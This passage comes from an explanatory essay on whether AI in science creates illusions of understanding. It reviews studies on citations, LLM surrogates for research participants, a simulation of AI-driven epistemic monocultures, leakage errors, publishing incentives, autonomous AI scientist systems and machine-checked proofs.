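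Citations measure attention, and diverse teams may get more of them because they are larger, richer or better connected. A more awkward problem for Messeri and Crockett is that AI papers also get more citations, 98.7% more a year in Hao and colleagues' data. If higher citation counts are evidence that diverse teams do better science, they are also evidence that scientists who use AI do better science.

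Two other findings that Messeri and Crockett cite support their argument more strongly. Scientists from minority groups tend to make more innovative contributions, but their colleagues take up those contributions less, so citations may understate what these scientists add. The topics that scientists choose also correlate with their race and gender. This is the most relevant evidence, because the worry is about questions that nobody asks, though the correlation could partly reflect which fields were open to which groups.

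It is also uncertain whether AI reduces the variety of people in science. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had 1.33 fewer members on average. Most of the difference was in junior scientists, who averaged 1.99 per team with AI and 2.89 without it. If science becomes more diverse mainly through its newcomers, having fewer junior scientists on teams could slow that change. But Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) found in *AI-qualizing Science* that AlphaFold benefited researchers at lower-ranked universities. Castro-Torres and colleagues report that AI's share of national research is highest in a belt of countries from Indonesia to Algeria, although sub-Saharan Africa produces little AI research relative to its population. Even if AI brings a wider range of people into science, they could all end up consulting the same few models.

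### Simulated people

AI surrogates for human participants are the hardest case, because their supporters promise more standpoints. Psychologists have long relied on participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. If a language model could answer as a Bolivian farmer or a retired Korean welder would, even a laboratory with little money could study people its researchers will never meet.

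Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026) describes some impressive matches between AI models and people. GPT-3.5 reproduced people's moral judgements of hundreds of scenarios, such as yelling at a waiter. Researchers trained another model, Centaur, on more than 10 million responses from 160 psychology studies, and it closely predicted the results of experiments that weren't in its training data. One team said its exploratory research cost $2,125 with Surrogates and estimated that it would have cost $375,000 with people.

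Centaur also treated cutting off a village elder's beard to shame him as morally equivalent to cutting it off to shave him. In *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that language models differ fundamentally from people because they rely on statistical patterns and have no bodily experience. Discover Magazine's *How AI Systems Fail the Human Test* quotes their conclusion that the models are "fundamentally and unpredictably different in behavior". The unpredictability matters because a researcher could correct for a consistent error.

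Better models don't always make better Surrogates, though a newer model may well distinguish shaming from shaving. Nautilus reports on work by the language scientists Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen, who compared models' predictions with the time people take to read a sentence. Until 2022, models that were better at predicting the next word also matched human reading times better. Since then the match has worsened as the models have improved, because people struggle with sentences that strain their memory and the models don't.

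In their later article, *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, Crockett and Messeri warn that researchers may overestimate how widely their findings apply, even if Surrogates match human data perfectly. As Nautilus recounts the argument, online platforms have already led psychologists to study what people do at a computer and to miss people who don't have one. Researchers then check Surrogates against data from those same computer tasks. A Surrogate that passes this check is a good copy of what Crockett and Messeri call "the tamed laboratory subject", but it may be a poor guide to how a Bolivian farmer would respond. Researchers most want Surrogates for people they can't reach, but they lack those people's answers to check the Surrogates against.

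A reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, accepts this critique as "correct but incomplete". It distinguishes between using language models to replace participants and using them to make it easier to study a wider range of real people, with humans validating the results. For instance, a model might translate a questionnaire into ten languages, and native speakers could check the translations. The distinction seems right, and it fits Crockett and Messeri's stated aim of a more inclusive cognitive science.

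Pilot studies fall between the two uses. Supporters of Surrogates mostly propose using them to test ideas cheaply, so that researchers run the real experiment with human participants only if the simulated one looks promising. The real experiment can then reveal that a Surrogate predicted an effect that doesn't exist. But if the Surrogate wrongly predicts no effect, researchers won't run the experiment that would have shown the mistake.

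## Can better AI remove the risk? Remedies and replies

Messeri and Crockett claim that better AI will not eliminate illusions of understanding and may make them worse. Engineers can build tools that invent fewer references and misread less data, but correct answers can also create illusions, as Sloman and Rabb's experiments suggested. Scientists also have less reason to check a tool that is right more often.

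Suppose an Oracle invents one reference in ten. A researcher who uses it soon learns to look up every paper, and she reads some of them. If next year's version invents none, she can stop checking. Her reviews will contain fewer mistakes, but she may know less about her field while feeling better informed.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues that the danger grows as AI improves, because fluent writing becomes easier to mistake for knowledge, and that it persists even when the AI has its facts right. The paper attributes the danger partly to language models having no internal way to verify what they write. That seems less persuasive now that AI systems write proofs that separate software can check, but the argument that readers mistake fluency for knowledge doesn't depend on it.

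These are arguments rather than experimental findings, but an experimenter could test them by giving researchers tools with different error rates, then comparing how well the researchers think they understand the results with how well they can explain them. Better design might also help where better accuracy doesn't. In the chatbot experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues, one design brought people's perceived understanding closer to their actual understanding than a standard chatbot did, so a technical fix seems possible for at least part of the problem.

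### What Messeri and Crockett recommend

Messeri and Crockett ask scientists who plan to use AI to say which of the four visions they have in mind, because each carries different risks. They advise them to stay within their own expertise, work in diverse teams, scrutinise tools built by companies and question the demand for ever more output.

Expertise helps most when it includes knowing how a tool fails. *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum, 2026) gives the example of structural biologists, who learn to assume that every protein structure is probably wrong in some way and to adjust their conclusions. A newcomer who downloads the same structure hasn't learned to do this.

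*Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (Crockett, 2026) gives more specific advice about companies. It recommends tools built for particular scientific tasks, open-source models with clear documentation, and disclosure of industry funding. Companies can change their models without warning, so a psychologist who repeats her published analysis months later may get a different answer. If she uses an open model, she can keep a copy of that version, which makes her work easier to repeat. But this does little for variety if every other psychologist uses the same model.

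Crockett also told Scientific American that funders may need to protect money for research that AI can't do. In a later talk, which Ross reported in November 2026, Crockett said the US government was cutting funds for basic research while spending more on AI research.

AI wrote all but one section of *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), a paper about a method for training neural networks. In the section they wrote themselves, the researchers try to act on Messeri and Crockett's warning. They cite the pair, list what they inspected by hand, including theorem statements and experimental logs, and invite other specialists to look for overstated claims. The invitation may be the better safeguard, because outsiders are less likely to share the researchers' illusions.

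### A simulated research community

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) used a simulation to study when shared AI advice harms a research community. A hundred simulated teams work on the same problem, and each team's method consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions. In drug research, one decision might be whether to test on a particular animal. AI can advise on ten of the decisions. In the main runs, the value of each decision depends on nine others, so a change that helps one team may hurt another.

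In each round, a team has a 10% chance of copying its most successful neighbour. Otherwise it either asks the AI for advice or tries changing one decision within its own specialism. It keeps a change only if its score improves. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times and compared the results with those of communities without AI.

The first AI advised every team to copy the ten AI-related decisions of whichever team was currently doing best. This reduced diversity, with pairs of teams disagreeing on 25% fewer decisions on average over a run. But it improved final scores when the problem split fairly cleanly into the AI's half and the other half, as long as teams didn't ask for advice too often. In the main runs, the advice helped when an average decision depended on no more than two decisions from the other half. When it depended on three, the advice made little difference at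 best, and heavy use lowered scores.

A laboratory could run into the same trouble by copying the image-analysis settings of the best laboratory in its field. If those settings work only with the best laboratory's dye, and the laboratory copying them uses a different one, its results will get worse.

Diversity fell most when the problem could be divided cleanly into parts, which is also when the advice helped. A community can lose variety because its members have all found something better, so it is harder to infer harm from Hao and colleagues' finding that papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics.

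Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two technical fixes. Picking advice at random from the top tenth of teams worked only for problems that split cleanly into separate parts. Tailored advice, which showed each team which one of the ten decisions to change for the biggest improvement, helped with a much wider range of problems. At low rates of use, it also preserved or slightly increased diversity. A more capable version that could recommend two changes at once did better still.

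The results support Messeri and Crockett's worry about a single tool that everyone uses. Uniform advice brought quick gains, but communities whose teams had broad skills often ended up worse off than without AI. The success of tailored advice suggests that better technology can help with monocultures. Fazelpour and colleagues add that technology isn't enough, because laboratories would have to write down much that they now do by habit. Teams also did better when they focused their own efforts on decisions that AI couldn't help with.

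The tailored AI had perfect information about each team's method and about what every change would do, which no real tool has. Fazelpour and colleagues tested a version that made mistakes, and it did only slightly worse. A more important assumption is that teams could tell immediately whether advice had helped, so bad advice wasted only one round, whereas a real team might follow it for three years and publish the results.

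In the simulation, AI was most useful to communities of narrow specialists, who had the most gaps to fill, whereas Messeri and Crockett consider AI riskiest for people working outside their field. The simulated specialists were safe because they were assumed to judge any advice perfectly, even on decisions they knew nothing about.

The simulated teams also couldn't switch to a problem that suited AI better, so the simulation tests whether AI narrows scientists' methods but not whether it narrows their questions. And as Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge, the agents had no beliefs that could be false, so they couldn't have any illusions.

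### Ordinary errors and bad incentives

Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 letter on replication with Messeri and Crockett, put more weight on ordinary mistakes. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, an essay on their blog AI as Normal Technology, they report that an error called leakage has affected about 650 papers in 30 disciplines. Leakage happens when a model gets information during training or testing that it wouldn't have in real use. For example, a university might train a model to predict which students will fail a course, using records that show who later booked a resit. The model would look very accurate in testing but do much worse on students who hadn't taken the exam yet. Leakage also explained claims in a line of political science research that models could predict civil wars with well over 90% accuracy.

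Kapoor and Narayanan think researchers could avoid most such errors if they knew what to look for, and with 17 colleagues they have published a 32-item checklist. Other scientists can often check this kind of work by downloading the code and data, which is much cheaper than repeating an experiment on people. This is a more hopeful view than Messeri and Crockett's, but it concerns only wrong results.

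Their explanation of why the errors persist is closer to Messeri and Crockett's. Researchers who expect too much of AI tend to treat a poor result as their own mistake and keep adjusting the model. When the result is surprisingly good, they believe the model has found a pattern no human could have thought of. A checklist would help them find the resit column only if they were suspicious enough to look.

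Requarth (2026) argues in *AI won't fix a broken system* that the problem lies in how science rewards its workers. Universities and funders count papers, grants and citations, so scientists choose safe projects that reliably produce them. In a 2015 survey that Requarth cites, 69% of American scientists said the focus on quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. He quotes another analysis that compares AI to extra lanes on a highway where a tollbooth is causing the delay.

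Requarth also cites a study of more than two million preprints in which scientists who used language models posted up to 60% more manuscripts. Complex writing used to be associated with a higher chance of publication, but among papers written with a language model it was associated with a lower one. He suggests that researchers may be using polished prose to make shallow work look better. Reviewers may also have come to distrust that kind of prose, and publication is only a rough measure of quality, so the study doesn't establish how good the papers are.

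If incentives are the main problem, they could lead to shallow papers and narrower research even among scientists who have no illusions of understanding. In a 2025 survey reported by Aiken and colleagues, 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 22% of those in the United States thought AI would improve the quality of their work. Many seem to have adopted AI without expecting it to improve their work, which fits this explanation, though some may use it only for chores where quality hardly matters.

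Messeri and Crockett also want scientists to question the demand for output, so they largely agree with Requarth. But if he is right, questioning that demand should be the first remedy, because warning a junior researcher about illusions won't help much if she loses her job to someone with twice as many papers.

### The case for AI scientists

Some researchers want AI to play a much larger role in science. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that people's limited capacity to process information, form hypotheses and test them is increasingly holding science back, and that systems of cooperating AI agents can expand that capacity. It supports such systems only if new institutions provide better verification and accountability. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise accepts that language models carry a risk of "cognitive monoculture". It adds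 that a model nobody can interpret may be excellent at finding ideas but a liability in justifying them.

In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that formed hypotheses, ran an online experiment with 288 people and wrote three psychology papers from the data. Each paper took about 17 hours of processing and cost about $114, on top of roughly $4,500 for the participants. When the researchers ran one study five more times from the design stage on, the analyses varied but the broad conclusions were the same. In one paper, only two of the system's five hypotheses got even partial support, so it did not simply confirm its own expectations.

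Wehr and colleagues conclude that structured inquiry can produce valid knowledge "without requiring human-like understanding". But human experts had to judge the quality of the work. They praised its statistics and coverage of the literature, but found misrepresented theories, claims the data didn't support and a significant relationship the system had failed to discuss. The experts could find these flaws because they understood the subject. Explore Science, which owns the system, paid for the work and employs some of the authors.

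The system also used two ready-made computer tasks and a questionnaire, all of which people could complete online. In the talk that Ross reported, Crockett called research of this kind "DEAD", short for decontextualised, engineered, anonymised and disembodied. The label is harsh, and a test of visual memory may lose little by being online. But online questionnaires brought a shift away from observing behaviour, and producing finished studies for under $5,000 could speed it up.

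*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also argues for looking beyond results. It introduces a method for checking an AI agent's steps for untested hypotheses, ignored evidence and unresolved contradictions. Later systems may make fewer of these mistakes. If they make none, the remaining question is whether people still need to understand the results.

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They argue that people should still lead research, because one of its essential aims is for humans to understand the world and decide together what to do in it. They would let AI do a task only if the scientific community could still explain and challenge the results, and kept the skills to do so. People would still decide which questions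 matter and what the findings mean.

An obvious objection is that patients could die while scientists try to understand a cure that AI working alone could have delivered five years sooner. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors could use the treatment once trials had shown that it works, as they used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing why it works. In exceptional emergencies, Heidari and Mohseni would let AI do the research without human understanding, subject to a democratic decision. They admit that a drawback remains, because money spent on explaining old results can't pay for new ones.

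### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Mathematics offers the clearest test of what happens when errors disappear. Heidari and Mohseni note that in October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results produced by an internal AI model. Many had proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. This check shows that the formal statement follows from the premises, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended.

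A correct proof can leave its readers with little understanding. For example, a computer can prove that every even number from 4 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes by listing a pair for each. Anyone who reads the list will know that the claim is true but not why, and can't tell from the list alone whether 1,002 fits the pattern.

Mathematicians argued over a similar problem after Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem in the 1970s by using a computer to check more cases than any person could. Heidari and Mohseni say mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program. An AI-generated proof may have no strategy that anyone understands. In the talk, Crockett quoted a Dartmouth professor's view that what people learn by solving a problem matters more than the answer.

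Machine-checked proofs support Messeri and Crockett's claim that making AI more accurate doesn't by itself give people understanding, but they don't show that people will think they understand. A mathematician who can't follow a proof usually knows it, and the long argument over the proof of the four-colour theorem shows how much that can bother people. The illusion of understanding may be more likely among those who hear that a problem has been solved but never read the proof.

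Heidari and Mohseni suggest labeling results as "verified" or "understood" as a simple precaution. Authors would state whether any human can explain why an AI-found result holds, and whether their own argument relies on results that nobody can explain. The labels are useful only if authors judge their own understanding accurately, and those who overrate it will choose the wrong label in good faith. Reviewers would have to ask them to explain the result.

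Most of science has no equivalent of Lean. Aiken and colleagues point out that many research tasks have no answer key for checking an AI's output. No program can certify that a theory of friendship is correct, so outside mathematics, scientists often need some understanding of a result even to judge whether it is true.

### Learning to do research

Scientists have traditionally acquired that understanding by doing the work that AI can now do for them. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI assistance later understood it less well and were worse at finding errors than those who learned without it. The AI also didn't save them a significant amount of time. A student who gives her data analysis to an AI may never learn to do it herself, unlike a professor who already knows how.

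Messeri and Crockett have also applied their argument to graduate training, according to South Shore Press' *Graduate education explores challenges posed by artificial intelligence in scientific research*. Heidari and Mohseni recommend that students learn to choose questions, carry out methods and interpret results without AI before delegating any of this work to it. Universities can't reliably detect AI use, so Heidari and Mohseni would have students defend their methods aloud and analyse data in front of examiners.

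Their own paper shows why testing people makes more sense than policing their tools. Heidari discloses that the AI model Claude suggested the wording of the paper's central definition and of its test for delegating work to AI. By their proposed standard, this is fine as long as the two of them can defend the wording without help.

The supply of students may also be at risk. Ross reports Crockett's warning that some technology companies offer young people fellowships to skip college or leave doctoral programmes, while Anthropic pays academics to train Claude to reproduce their expertise. Supervisors also have a reason to neglect training, since a professor who works with AI can publish faster than one who spends months teaching a student to do the same analysis. Heidari and Mohseni want universities to give weight to mentoring when they hire and promote. They want it judged by what former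 students go on to do, because counting co-authored papers would reward professors who let AI write them.
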